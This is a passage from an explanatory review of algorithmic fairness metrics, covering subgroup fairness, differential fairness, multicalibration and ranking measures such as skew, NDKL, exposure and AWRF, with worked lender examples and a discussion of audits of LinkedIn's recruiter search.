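The clearest improvement was on Communities and Crime, the dataset of American communities. The largest score fell from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. Removing nearly all the measured unfairness raised the error to about 0.21, as the team had found in their first paper.

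These scores are easier to judge as counts. Multiplying a score by the number of examples gives the difference between the group's number of false positives and the number it would have at the overall rate. For the worst group, this difference fell from about 52 communities to fewer than 10. In exchange, the classifier got about 80 more communities wrong overall. Kearns and colleagues interpret the change as shrinking a gap from 26 percentage points to less than 5 in a group making up 10% of the population. That is correct for a group of that size, but a score of 0.005 would also allow a gap of 50 points in a group with 1% of the weight, or about 20 communities.

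On Law School, error rose roughly in proportion to the drop in unfairness. On Student, the method reduced the score to zero while increasing error by about 2 percentage points.

The algorithm was least successful on the Adult dataset, where it had not converged after about 180,000 rounds. The error was still oscillating, the unfairness was very noisy, and a stricter γ did not consistently lead to a higher error. The team still found useful classifiers by keeping the best combinations of error and unfairness from all the rounds, so the algorithm can be used to search for good models even where it does not meet the γ that the developer asked for. Student showed similar problems, while Communities and Crime and Law School settled down after some thousands of rounds.

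Training on single attributes only, using a version of the reductions method, left much larger subgroup disparities than the subgroup method did on every dataset except Law School. Tightening the single-attribute limits reduced the subgroup score on every dataset except Student, but by less than the subgroup method did. Law School's small number of protected attributes can't explain the exception, because Adult has even fewer and showed a large difference. The difference on Student was small in absolute terms, since single-attribute training got the score down to 0.002, which is less than one false positive among 396 students.

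Since the regression auditor might have missed the worst groups, the team checked it on Communities and Crime by brute force. They reduced the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and scored 400 subgroups in each round. Before any fairness penalty, the largest score was 0.028, and 61% of the subgroups scored above 0.02. By round 1,301, the largest score was below 0.0028. In between, the direction of the disparity flipped several times between mostly white and mostly black communities.

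This check supports the auditor, but only in an easy setting. With two attributes and a threshold at zero, a group depends only on the ratio and signs of the two weights, so many of the 400 groups are duplicates. Most of the others come in complementary pairs, which must have equal scores. The main experiment had 18 attributes and no comparable check. All the study's figures come from the training data.

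### The objection that small minorities go unprotected

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that the size weight reduces protection for the groups that most often face discrimination. In their toy example, members of the majority have a 0.8 chance of a positive decision and members of the minority have a 0.1 chance. If the minority shrinks while these chances stay the same, the size-weighted score falls from 0.175 when the minority is half the population to 0.063 when it is 10% and 0.007 when it is 1%.

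They acknowledge a utilitarian defence of the weight, that improving the position of a large group may raise total welfare more than improving that of a small one. They reply that total welfare can be high while many people do badly. They argue that subgroup fairness fails to capture what intersectional scholars and activists have asked for, but they do not reject it altogether.

Their alternative, differential fairness, has no weight. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of groups i and j,

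e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε.

This is the min/max ratio on a logarithmic scale, calculated for every outcome and reported for the outcome with the largest disparity. In the lender example, the ratio is 0.55/0.20 = 2.75 for approvals and 0.80/0.45 = 1.78 for rejections, so ε = ln 2.75 = 1.01. For the favourable outcome alone, the American four-fifths rule corresponds to ε = 0.22. In the toy example, ε is 2.08 whatever the size of the minority.

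If differential fairness holds with a given ε for every combination of attributes, it also holds with that ε for the coarser groups, just as a limit on the maximum deviation does. A limit on the size-weighted score for the combinations doesn't guarantee the same limit for the coarser groups. On the COMPAS data on reoffending, Foulds and colleagues measured a largest size-weighted score of 0.066 for gender alone and 0.060 for combinations of race and gender. The score for gender alone can be larger because covariances are additive, so when several combinations deviate in the same direction, their scores add up to a larger score for the coarser group that contains them.

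The team trained neural networks with a penalty on ε. On Adult, ε fell from 1.65 to 0.43 and accuracy from 83.9% to 81.1%. On COMPAS, ε fell from 0.77 to 0.18 and accuracy from 70.0% to 68.6%. These values of ε were calculated from the predicted probabilities. When calculated from the yes-or-no decisions, ε on Adult fell only from 2.12 to 1.60, which still allows one group's chance of some outcome to be about five times another's. On COMPAS, it still fell to a similar level, 0.21.

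Foulds and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the size-weighted score. On COMPAS, this penalty did not improve the scores of small groups, while the penalty on ε helped groups of all sizes. They used their own training procedure instead of the algorithm by Kearns and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't test that algorithm. On Adult, the two networks also differed in accuracy by more than 2 percentage points.

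Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that removing the weight makes estimation harder. Without it, their guarantee depends on the number of examples in each group instead of the total. They consider this tradeoff acceptable because their intended use differs from that of Kearns and colleagues, who wanted to protect every group that an adversary could single out. Foulds and colleagues expect two or three attributes and between 4 and 32 groups, for which a developer can often collect enough data.

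One suggestion for handling tiny groups is to smooth the rates by adding a small constant to each count. The choice of constant can then determine the result. Suppose a group has two members and neither is approved. Adding 1 to the approvals and 1 to the rejections gives an estimated selection rate of 0.25. Adding 0.1 to each gives 0.045. Compared with group D's rate of 0.55, the first estimate gives an ε of about 0.8 and the second about 2.5.

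The estimation argument is sound for groups like that one, but it does not justify group E's low rank. E's selection rate is 30 percentage points below average, and the standard error of that gap is 4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Size weighting still ranks E fourth out of five because it lowers a small group's score whether or not the data are sufficient to establish the gap.

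### A minimum size, or a gentler weight

One way to keep the statistical benefit is to set a minimum group size and treat all groups above it alike. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) does this for models that predict probabilities. Such a model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people given a probability of 70% turn out positive. Calibration for one large group is a weak requirement. A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged community the group's average chance of repaying, and the predictions would be calibrated for that group without distinguishing its most reliable borrowers from the rest.

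Multicalibration requires approximate calibration within every group in a large class, including overlapping groups such as the reliable borrowers in that community, provided the available data can identify them. Each group must make up at least a minimum share of the population, and the permitted error is the same for all of them, whatever their size. In the lender example, a 5% minimum would leave D and E with no protection, while a 1% minimum would give E as much protection as A.

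Lowering the minimum share increases the number of examples needed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first give a bound on this number that grows with the sixth power of 1/(minimum share), so halving the minimum multiplies the bound by 64. They then improve this bound. As with subgroup fairness, finding a group that violates multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning. Unlike limits on selection rates or error rates, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. The researchers prove that a developer can adjust any existing predictor to be multicalibrated without increasing its squared error.

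Another option is a weight that matches the noise. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose this for measuring how far a model is from multicalibration. For each group, they sort the members by predicted probability and add up the differences between actual outcomes and predictions along the list. The group's miscalibration D(g) is the largest total, ignoring its sign, over any unbroken stretch of the list, divided by the number of members. They then report

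the maximum over all groups of D(g) × σ(all)/σ(g),

where σ(g) is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce in the group's overall total if the model were perfectly calibrated. For groups with similar predictions, σ(g) shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so the weight grows with the square root of its share.

Applying square-root weights to the selection rates in the lender example shows how this differs from the other two approaches.

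| Group | Unweighted deviation | Deviation × √share | Deviation × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

C still comes first, but E moves up from fourth to second. The square-root weight ranks groups roughly by the strength of the evidence for a gap, which suits someone deciding where to investigate. It does not measure how badly the model treats the people in a group, and a large group with a modest gap can still outrank a small group with a severe one.

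Guy and colleagues report that their metric becomes noisy when deviations aren't weighted by group size. They also see a practical advantage in taking the maximum weighted deviation, because it mostly reflects large groups while predictions for them are poor, then smaller groups once developers have fixed those predictions. They still recommend leaving out groups with fewer than about 10 members.

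### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) uses another form of the size-weighted deviation. It compares two populations, such as a training set and a census, or the people a model approves and the people it rejects, by finding the group whose share differs most between them. In the lender example, C makes up 12% of approved applicants and 18% of rejected ones, a discrepancy of 0.06. For E the figures are 0.4% and 1.6%, a discrepancy of 0.012.

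These are the size-weighted deviations of 0.015 and 0.003 multiplied by four. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, by the same team, proves the general relation:

discrepancy = size-weighted deviation / [r × (1 − r)].

The divisor is the same for every group, so the worst group is always the same under both measures. Dividing by it removes the problem with rare decisions, because the discrepancy can then reach 1 at any selection rate. It doesn't help small groups, because their rank stays the same.

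Němeček and colleagues restrict the groups to conjunctions of attribute values, which are easier to understand than linear rules. On one US census dataset, the worst conjunction was "white women", while the worst linear group needed a formula with 18 coefficients. They prove that the number of examples needed grows only linearly with the number of attributes, but it can still be large. For ten yes-or-no attributes, with 5,000 approved and 5,000 rejected applicants, their bound at 90% confidence is that the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by at most 0.19, which is three times C's discrepancy. Reducing this margin to 0.02 would take about 470,000 approved and 470,000 rejected applicants. In experiments on ten census comparisons, the estimates settled much sooner than those of two standard distances between distributions, total variation and Wasserstein.

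The team finds the worst group with mixed-integer optimisation. A yes-or-no variable for each attribute value records whether it is part of the conjunction, and a general-purpose solver searches for the setting that gives the worst group. Unlike a regression auditor, the solver can prove that no worse group exists, although this may take exponentially long. It did so within ten minutes in all but 13 runs, on comparisons with up to 5 billion possible groups. The team excluded groups with fewer than 10 examples. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit, includes this search and a test of whether one chosen group stays within a tolerance.

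The 2026 paper uses the same kind of search in training. The solver first finds the most accurate classifier with no fairness constraints, then a second search looks for that classifier's worst group. If that group's score exceeds γ, the program adds a constraint for that group alone and solves the problem again. This continues until the search finds no violation or time runs out. In experiments on five census tasks, the program never needed more than 47 constraints, even though one task had 56 million possible groups.

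The paper also tested the regression auditor of Kearns and colleagues. The solver searched the same linear groups and consistently found some with notably higher scores than those the auditor found. A developer relying on regression could therefore declare a model γ-fair when it is not, so the 2018 results on 18 attributes seem somewhat optimistic.

The team trained classifiers with a limit, γ, on the size-weighted deviation in false positive rates, because constraining the discrepancy itself made the problem too hard to solve in the time available. With 10,000 training examples and γ usually set to 0.01, the classifiers met the limit almost exactly on the training data, with a modest loss of accuracy. On new data, the largest score was mostly less than one and a half times the limit. The approach is practical only for small models such as linear classifiers and short lists of rules. Given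 four hours, the solver sometimes had trouble finding a good classifier made of just three rules.

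## How do ranking systems report their most under-represented group?

A lender's model can in principle approve every applicant, but a ranking can move one candidate up only by moving another down. Recruiters searching a job site typically start at the top and may never reach the later pages, so a group can make up a fair share of the full list and still go unseen.

Evaluators look at who fills the first k places. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, compared one protected group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list, giving more weight to the earlier cut-offs. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, extended this idea to any number of groups for LinkedIn. Their measures count places, whereas exposure measures estimate how much attention each place receives.

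### Skew, MinSkew and MaxSkew

The skew of a group at k is

ln(the group's share of the top k ÷ its desired share).

A skew of zero means that the group is exactly on target. The logarithm makes excess and shortfall symmetrical, so twice the desired share gives +0.69 and half gives −0.69. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group and MaxSkew is the highest. The actual and desired shares each add up to 1, so one group can exceed its target only if another falls short. MinSkew is therefore never above zero and MaxSkew is never below it.

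Suppose the lender ranks its 10,000 applicants for a special loan and an officer reads the first 20 files. Each group's desired share is its share of the applicant pool.

| Group | Desired share | Places in top 20 | Share of top 20 | Ratio | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12 | 60% | 1.20 | +0.18 |
| B | 30% | 6 | 30% | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 15% | 2 | 10% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| D | 4% | 0 | 0% | 0 | −∞ |
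| E | 1% | 0 | 0% | 0 | −∞ |

With pool shares as the target, the ratio column is the group's selection rate divided by the overall selection rate. For A, that is 12 in 5,000 divided by 20 in 10,000, or 1.20. MaxSkew is 0.18, and MinSkew, the logarithm of the lowest ratio, is minus infinity.

The desired distribution can come from the candidate pool, but Geyik and colleagues also mention legal mandates and voluntary commitments as sources. Using the shares among all candidates corresponds roughly to demographic parity, and using the shares among qualified candidates corresponds to equal opportunity, which requires qualified people from every group to have the same chance of selection. LinkedIn used the shares among qualified candidates, counting everyone who matches the recruiter's search as qualified. *They're All Doctors* (2024), a paper on image search, uses equal shares for all groups.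 With five groups, the target would be 20% each, and B, which is exactly on target in the table, would have a skew of +0.41. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey, describes skew as strongly normative because someone has to specify a target for every group.

A target based on a platform's own members can hide a disparity in who joined. Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2021), in *How Fair is Fairness-aware Representative Ranking and Methods for Fair Ranking*, imagine 15 people eligible for a job, ten from one group and five from another. All ten of the first group are on the platform, but only two of the second. A representative top six would have four people from the first group and two from the second if drawn from all 15 people, but five and one if drawn from the platform's members. The lower-ranked of the second group's two members then misses out. Both groups have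 a skew of zero relative to the platform's membership, but relative to everyone eligible, the second group has half its desired share and a skew of −0.69.

### When a group is missing from the top k

Minus infinity is a poor description of groups D and E, because small groups are often absent by chance. If the lender picked 20 applicants at random, E would be absent about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and D about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). At least one of them would be absent about 90% of the time.

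Deliberate balancing doesn't solve this either. The most proportional top 20 gives ten places to A, six to B and three to C, which leaves one for D or E. Whichever group misses out has a skew of minus infinity. If E gets the place, it has 5% of the top 20, five times its desired share, and MaxSkew rises to 1.61.

Geyik and colleagues note that the formula may need adjusting to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but they do not specify an adjustment, and the choice greatly affects the results. One option is to add half a person to every group's count before computing the shares. This gives D a skew of −0.59, making it the worst-off group, while E, with nobody in the top 20, has a skew of +0.80 and appears over-represented. Adding one extra person, divided among the groups in proportion to their desired shares, avoids this problem. But it gives every absent group a skew of −3.04, whether its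 desired share is 1% or 50%, although the absence of the larger group would be far more suspicious.

Ghosh and colleagues instead drop the logarithm and report the min/max ratio, which for the lender is 0 ÷ 1.20 = 0. This ratio is finite, but it is zero whenever any group is missing, so it does not distinguish this top 20 from one filled entirely by A.

Measuring further down the list makes a small group less likely to be absent by chance. In a random order, D's chance of being absent from the top k falls below 5% at k = 74 and E's at k = 299. But a group can reach its desired share of the first 300 places without having any members on the page that people read.

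Evaluators can also combine many searches by adding up each group's places before calculating the skew. Averaging the MinSkew values doesn't help, because one infinite value makes the average infinite. Over 100 searches of similar pools, E should have about 20 of the 2,000 places in the top 20s, so its complete absence would be very hard to attribute to chance. But opposite errors cancel in the totals, so a group with twice its desired share in half of the searches and no places in the other half would have a combined skew of zero. For a single short list, the plain counts ("no places, 0.2 expected") are more informative than any adjusted logarithm.

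### A single figure for the whole list

Skew also depends on the choice of k. To cover every cut-off at once, Geyik and colleagues use normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence, or NDKL. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For the first i places it is

KL(i) = Σ (group's share of the top i) × (group's skew at i).

For the lender's top 20, this is 0.60 × 0.182 + 0.30 × 0 − 0.10 × 0.405 = 0.069. NDKL is the average of KL(i) over every cut-off i from 1 to the end of the list, weighted by 1/log₂(i + 1). The weight is 1 at the first cut-off, 0.63 at the second and 0.23 at the twentieth.

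NDKL weights each group's skew by the group's share of the top i, so a missing group has zero weight and no longer produces an infinity. But this also means NDKL rises very little when a small group is excluded. If the lender left out E entirely and kept the other groups in proportion, the divergence would be only 0.010.

Placing one member of E first has a much larger effect. At i = 1 a single group has 100% of the places, so the divergence is ln(1/0.50) = 0.69 if that group is A and ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 if it is E. In a list of 20, the first cut-off alone would add 0.10 to NDKL in the first case and 0.65 in the second. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) gives NDKL's general limits as zero and the logarithm of 1/(smallest desired share). With more than one group, no list can reach zero, because the first place always goes to a single group. A given NDKL therefore means different things in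 pools with different group sizes.

NDKL does not show which group is under-represented. With two groups and a target of 50% each, its value is the same whether men or women fall short by a given amount, so Geyik and colleagues recommend skew for identifying the group. In *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness*, Sakai, Kim and Kang (2022) object that MinSkew and MaxSkew leave out every group between the extremes, and that both skew and NDKL fail when a desired share is zero, as can happen with narrow combinations of attributes. They prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a fixed upper limit because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

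They also propose measures for groups that have a natural order. In their example, a scholarship list should give 75% of its places to the lowest of four income classes and 25% to the second lowest. One system wrongly gives a quarter of the places to the third class, and another gives them to the fourth. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both, but the measures for ordered groups give the first system a better score.

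### LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithms

LinkedIn's method re-ranks results using the scores from an existing model. For every k, each group's count in the top k should lie between its desired share times k rounded down and the same number rounded up. Geyik and colleagues treat the lower limit as more important, and call a ranking feasible if it always meets that limit.

Under this rule, the lender's top 20 fails because C has two places instead of three. The rule allows D and E to be absent, since 0.8 and 0.2 both round down to zero. It guarantees D a place only from k = 25 and E only from k = 100. MinSkew therefore identifies D and E as the worst-off groups, even though only C has fewer places than the rule requires.

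The simplest algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. For each place k:

1. It checks whether any group would fall below its lower limit at k. If so, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from those groups.
2. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its upper limit.

Geyik and colleagues prove that this is always feasible with up to three groups, but it can fail with four or more, as it could with the lender's five groups. Suppose the best-scoring applicant is from E and takes first place. At k = 2, A is due a place and gets it. At k = 3, no group is due a place, so it goes to the next-best scorer, who is from D. At k = 4, A is due a second place and B its first, but only one place is available.

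Two variants, DetCons and DetRelaxed, take into account when each group will next be due a place. When no group is due one, DetCons picks the group that will be due one soonest, among those still under their upper limits. In the paper's example, three groups have desired shares of 55%, 30% and 15%, and they hold five, three and one of the first nine places. The first group will be due another place at k = 11 and the third at k = 14, so DetCons gives the tenth place to the first group. DetRelaxed rounds these positions up to whole numbers and uses the candidates' scores to break ties.

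Looking ahead puts very small groups at a disadvantage. With the lender's shares, DetCons would never place anyone from E before position 80, because some other group is always due a place sooner until E's deadline first ties with D's at that position. DetGreedy would put a member of E first if that person had the best score.

DetConstSort postpones its decisions and can revise them:

1. It raises a counter k until at least one group's lower limit increases. If several increase together, it handles the group with the highest-scoring next candidate first.
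2. It puts that group's next candidate in the first empty place and records k as the latest position that candidate may occupy.
3. It moves the candidate up past lower-scoring neighbours, as long as this pushes nobody beyond their own latest position.

With the lender's shares, A is due its first place at k = 2, and at k = 4 A is due a second and B its first. These three places fit within the first four. At every k, the lower limits add up to no more than k, which is why DetConstSort is feasible for any number of groups.

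### Simulations and the online test

Geyik and colleagues simulated attributes with two to ten possible values. For each number of values, they drw 100,000 random target distributions and created ten candidate sets per distribution, each with 100 randomly scored candidates per value. This gave a million ranking tasks for each number of values, and each algorithm produced a top 100 for every task.

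With up to three values, every algorithm was feasible. Beyond that, DetGreedy broke the lower limits at more and more positions as the number of values grew. DetCons and DetRelaxed never broke them, although the team could not prove that they never would. All four algorithms had far better MinSkew than ranking by score alone. DetGreedy had the weakest MinSkew of the four but kept the most high-scoring candidates near the top. DetConstSort kept slightly more of them there than DetCons and DetRelaxed, which had slightly better NDKL.

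Every group's scores came from the same distribution, so these results don't show what re-ranking costs when a model scores one group systematically lower.

LinkedIn chose DetGreedy for its recruiter search because it was simple to build and gender was the only attribute. For three weeks in 2018, a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters saw re-ranked results.

| Measure | Ranked by score | Re-ranked |
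|---|---|---|
| Searches meeting every lower limit | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

If these averages are natural logarithms, the worse-represented gender rose from about 77% of its desired share to about 99%. The 77% is somewhat uncertain because the paper's worked example gives the natural logarithm of 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 value (the natural logarithm is −0.69). If the test also used base 10, −0.259 would mean 55% of the desired share.

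When LinkedIn tested the balanced lists, the number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted changed by no more than about 1%, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all recruiters. The published figures do not break the messages down by gender, so it is unclear whether women received more.

The algorithm also needs to know each candidate's group, and LinkedIn's system used inferred gender. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested how wrong labels affect DetConstSort, using rankings of chess players, startup founders and equestrian athletes. They grouped people by gender and perceived race, then re-ranked them using labels that software had guessed from names or photographs. In the chess data, one program labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic. After re-ranking, the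 actual Hispanic men had a smaller share of the top places than before, and the whole list had a worse NDKL. The researchers advise against using inferred labels unless the labels are extremely accurate.

### An outside audit

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, tested LinkedIn's recruiter search without the company's knowledge. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that hides candidates more than three connections away from the user. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York and collected rankings of about 26,000 people. Forty searches used job titles such as "civil engineer", and the other 38 were detailed queries for specific positions, 30 of them based on real job postings. They repeated many of the searches on five consecutive days. Their program scrolled through the results without opening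 profiles because LinkedIn adjusts later rankings to a recruiter's behaviour.

The auditors inferred gender from first names, using US Social Security records and two commercial services. The labels matched manual ones in 95% of 5,700 checks. Race was much harder to infer. Software that guessed one of four categories from full names agreed with human annotators only 65.5% of the time, and merging the categories into "non-Hispanic White" and "other" raised this to 72%. They considered MinSkew too sensitive to such errors for race, and the disparities they found between the two racial groups followed no consistent pattern.

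For gender, they estimated the average MinSkew from 72 searches.

| First k places | Average MinSkew | Equivalent share of target |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

All four averages are significantly below LinkedIn's −0.011. This is good evidence that the lists the auditors saw were less balanced than those in LinkedIn's test, but it does not establish a bias against women. MinSkew measures whichever gender is more under-represented in each list, so chance alone pushes it below zero. If women made up 30% of a large pool, a random order would give an average MinSkew of about −0.22 in the top 25 and −0.09 in the top 100.

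The average skews for each gender are more informative, because they keep the direction. The auditors also computed them for randomly ordered lists.

| Lists | Women, top 25 | Men, top 25 | Women, top 100 | Men, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job titles | −0.253 | +0.012 | −0.104 | −0.046 |
| Specific positions | −0.144 | +0.040 | −0.090 | +0.002 |
| Random order | −0.105 | −0.064 | −0.072 | −0.037 |

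The random averages are negative because a shortfall lowers the logarithm by more than an equal excess raises it. In the top 25, the gap between men and women was 0.27 for job titles and 0.18 for specific positions, compared with 0.04 in random order. By the top 100, it had shrunk to 0.06–0.09. The disparity was therefore largest on the first pages, which recruiters are most likely to read.

Because the disparities fade further down the list, Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still applies some demographic adjustment. This is weak evidence, since each group's share of the top k must approach its share of the pool as k approaches the pool's size, however people are ranked. Six of the eight pools the team collected most completely had fewer than 200 people.

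The auditors also explain that some disparity near the top is unavoidable because few desired shares can be matched exactly. A group can have only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of three places. At k = 25, if women make up 30% of the pool, the best possible list has eight women and 17 men and a MinSkew of −0.029, which is below LinkedIn's −0.011. To correct for this, the auditors calculated the smallest skew possible with whole numbers of people at each k and subtracted it from the size of the observed skew. Women's skew in the top places was still well below −0.011. The correction works for two large groups but would not help in the lender's example, where subtracting a finite number still leaves E's skew at minus infinity.

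The auditors also used the repeated searches to measure each group's churn, the share of its members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day. For job titles, 81% of the women in the top 25 had dropped out four days later, compared with 73% of the men. In a statistical model of all searches with enough candidates, women's churn was about 7 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 and 4 points higher in the top 50, with no significant difference in the top 75 or top 100. The auditors could not tell whether people had left the list because they found jobs or because LinkedIn had reshuffled it.

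## How do exposure measures combine many groups in a ranking?

Skew gives every place in the top k the same weight, whereas exposure measures weight each place by the attention it is expected to receive. The weight for position j should ideally be the fraction of users who look at it, which a platform can estimate by experiment. Without such data, evaluators often use

1/log₂(1 + j),

the same weights as in NDKL. A group's exposure is the sum of the weights of its places.

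The lender's top 20 in the previous section had 12 applicants from A, six from B and two from C. Suppose that C's two applicants hold either the first two places or the last two, and that the other 18 places repeat a pattern of two from A and one from B.

| Group | Desired share | Share of places | Share of exposure, C first | Share of exposure, C last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 52.6% | 66.3% |
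| B | 30% | 30% | 24.2% | 27.2% |
| C | 15% | 10% | 23.2% | 6.5% |
| D | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| E | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

C's skew at k = 20 is −0.41 in both lists, but C gets about one and a half times its desired share of exposure in the first list and less than half that share in the second.

These figures depend on the weights. *Measuring Group Advantage* (Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner, 2021) uses weights of 1/j, which would reduce C's exposure in the last two places from 6.5% to 2.9%. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) also describes a geometric model, in which the reader has a fixed chance of stopping after each item. If that chance is one half, C's exposure falls below 0.001%. In a cascade model, readers are more likely to stop after a relevant item, so a candidate's exposure also depends on who is ranked above them.

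### Equal exposure, or exposure in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, propose three constraints. The simplest is parity, which requires the same average exposure per member in every group. This is the same as giving each group a share of exposure equal to its share of the candidates. The second constraint takes merit into account:

average exposure of group a ÷ average relevance of group a = the same value for every group.

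The third constraint replaces exposure with expected clicks. A candidate's expected clicks are their exposure multiplied by their relevance, which is the probability that a user would find them suitable.

The paper's example has three men with relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with relevances of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by relevance puts all the men first. The average relevance differs by only 0.03, but the average exposure is 0.71 for men and 0.39 for women, which is 45% less. The paper gives 30%, which does not match its formula. Parity would make the average exposures equal, and the merit constraint would give women 96% as much exposure as men.

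A single ranking usually can't satisfy such a constraint exactly, so Singh and Joachims randomise:

1. For N candidates, they define N² probabilities, one for each candidate in each position. The probabilities for each candidate add up to 1, and so do those for each position.
2. A linear program finds the probabilities that give users the most relevant results, on average, while meeting the constraint.
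3. A standard decomposition turns these probabilities into a mixture of at most (N − 1)² + 1 ordinary rankings. The system draws one of them for each user.

In the job example, parity reduced the ranking's usefulness, measured as the sum of relevance times position weight, by only 0.4%. But parity does not depend on relevance, so if the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would produce the same mixture of rankings and reduce usefulness by about a fifth. The merit constraint avoids this, but it relies on accurate relevance scores. If a model's scores are too low for one group, that group gets less exposure under this constraint and the result still counts as fair.

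Singh and Joachims write their constraints for two groups and note that developers can add one for every pair of groups and every attribute. For exact equality among the lender's five groups, four equations are enough. Randomising the rankings also makes it possible to treat very small groups fairly. The last place in a list of 20 has 3.2% of the exposure, so no single list can give E exactly its 1%. But first place has 14.2%, so E would get about 1% on average if one of its applicants came first in about one list in 14 and none appeared anywhere else.

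Evaluators can also use the merit constraint as a measure by dividing one group's ratio of exposure to relevance by another's. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) points out that this reduces to a plain exposure ratio when every candidate has a relevance of 1. With many groups, the natural summary is the min/max ratio, which is zero whenever a group has no exposure. If nobody in a group is relevant, its ratio is undefined.

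Singh and Joachims call the merit constraint "disparate treatment" and the click constraint "disparate impact", after two concepts in American discrimination law. *Fairness in Ranking*, a 2021 survey, objects that the second label is misleading, because the legal concept concerns departures from statistical parity and does not involve relevance. Raj and Ekstrand instead call them the "exposed utility ratio" and the "realized utility ratio".

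### Distance from a target distribution

Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) handles any number of groups by comparing two whole distributions: the groups' shares of exposure and their desired shares. Sapiezynski and colleagues proposed it in 2019. The version used most often in search research is

AWRF = 1 − JS(exposure shares, desired shares),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure that Sakai and colleagues preferred to KL divergence. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1, so an AWRF of 1 means a perfect match.

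For the lender, AWRF is 0.966 with C's applicants first and 0.954 with them last. The score barely registers that C has lost nearly three quarters of its exposure, partly because C goes from too much exposure to too little. The divergence of 0.046 in the second list is the sum of one term per group:

| Group | Contribution to the divergence, C last |
|---|---|
| A | 0.008 |
| B | 0.001 |
| C | 0.012 |
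| D | 0.020 |
| E | 0.005 |

A group with no exposure contributes exactly half its desired share. AWRF therefore behaves like a size-weighted average, and an excluded group of 1% contributes only 0.005. Over-representing such a group contributes more. One applicant from E in first place would contribute 0.049, about ten times as much as E's absence.

The Fair Ranking Track at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, used AWRF in 2022. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which systems list 500 Wikipedia articles for volunteer editors to improve. The organisers set the target exposure by averaging the distribution of groups among relevant articles with the distribution of the world's population (for location) or an equal split (for gender). This was a compromise, because using Wikipedia's own distribution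 would have rewarded systems for reproducing its biases, and requiring equal exposure would have ignored real differences in relevance.

The articles had nine attributes, including the subject's gender, occupation and region, and combining them gave more than 11 million groups. The 27 submitted runs had AWRF scores between 0.44 and 0.52. The organisers also scored each run on eight of the attributes separately, but published these scores only after multiplying them by a relevance score. Dividing by the relevance score gives the winning run an AWRF of roughly 0.87 to 0.99 on single attributes, compared with 0.50 on the full set of combinations.

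Some of this drop may reflect real intersectional disparities, but some would occur in any list, because 500 articles can represent only a small fraction of 11 million groups, and each missing group adds half its desired share to the divergence. Splitting groups more finely can never reduce the divergence, so AWRF scores are comparable only when the groups are the same.

In the track's second task, each system produced 100 lists of 20 articles per search. The organisers scored these by expected exposure loss, the sum over groups of the squared difference between actual and target exposure. A lower loss is better, and using finer groups tends to reduce it. For example, if a gap of 0.10 is spread evenly over ten subgroups, the sum of squares falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The best run had a loss of 1.1 on the full set of attribute combinations but between 4.8 and 22 on single attributes. Adding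 attributes can therefore make the same lists look fairer by this measure and less fair by the other.

Both measures allow partial membership, so an article about two regions can count towards each. They can also treat "unknown" as a group, but that group then needs a target. World population figures don't indicate how many articles should have no location, so in the second task the organisers took that proportion from the relevant articles. In the first task they ignored articles without any known labels, so the score depends only on the labelled articles, however few there are. Missing labels are common for some attributes. Wikidata, the database that supplies the labels, records a country of citizenship for only 74% of people.

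### The largest gap in pairwise comparisons

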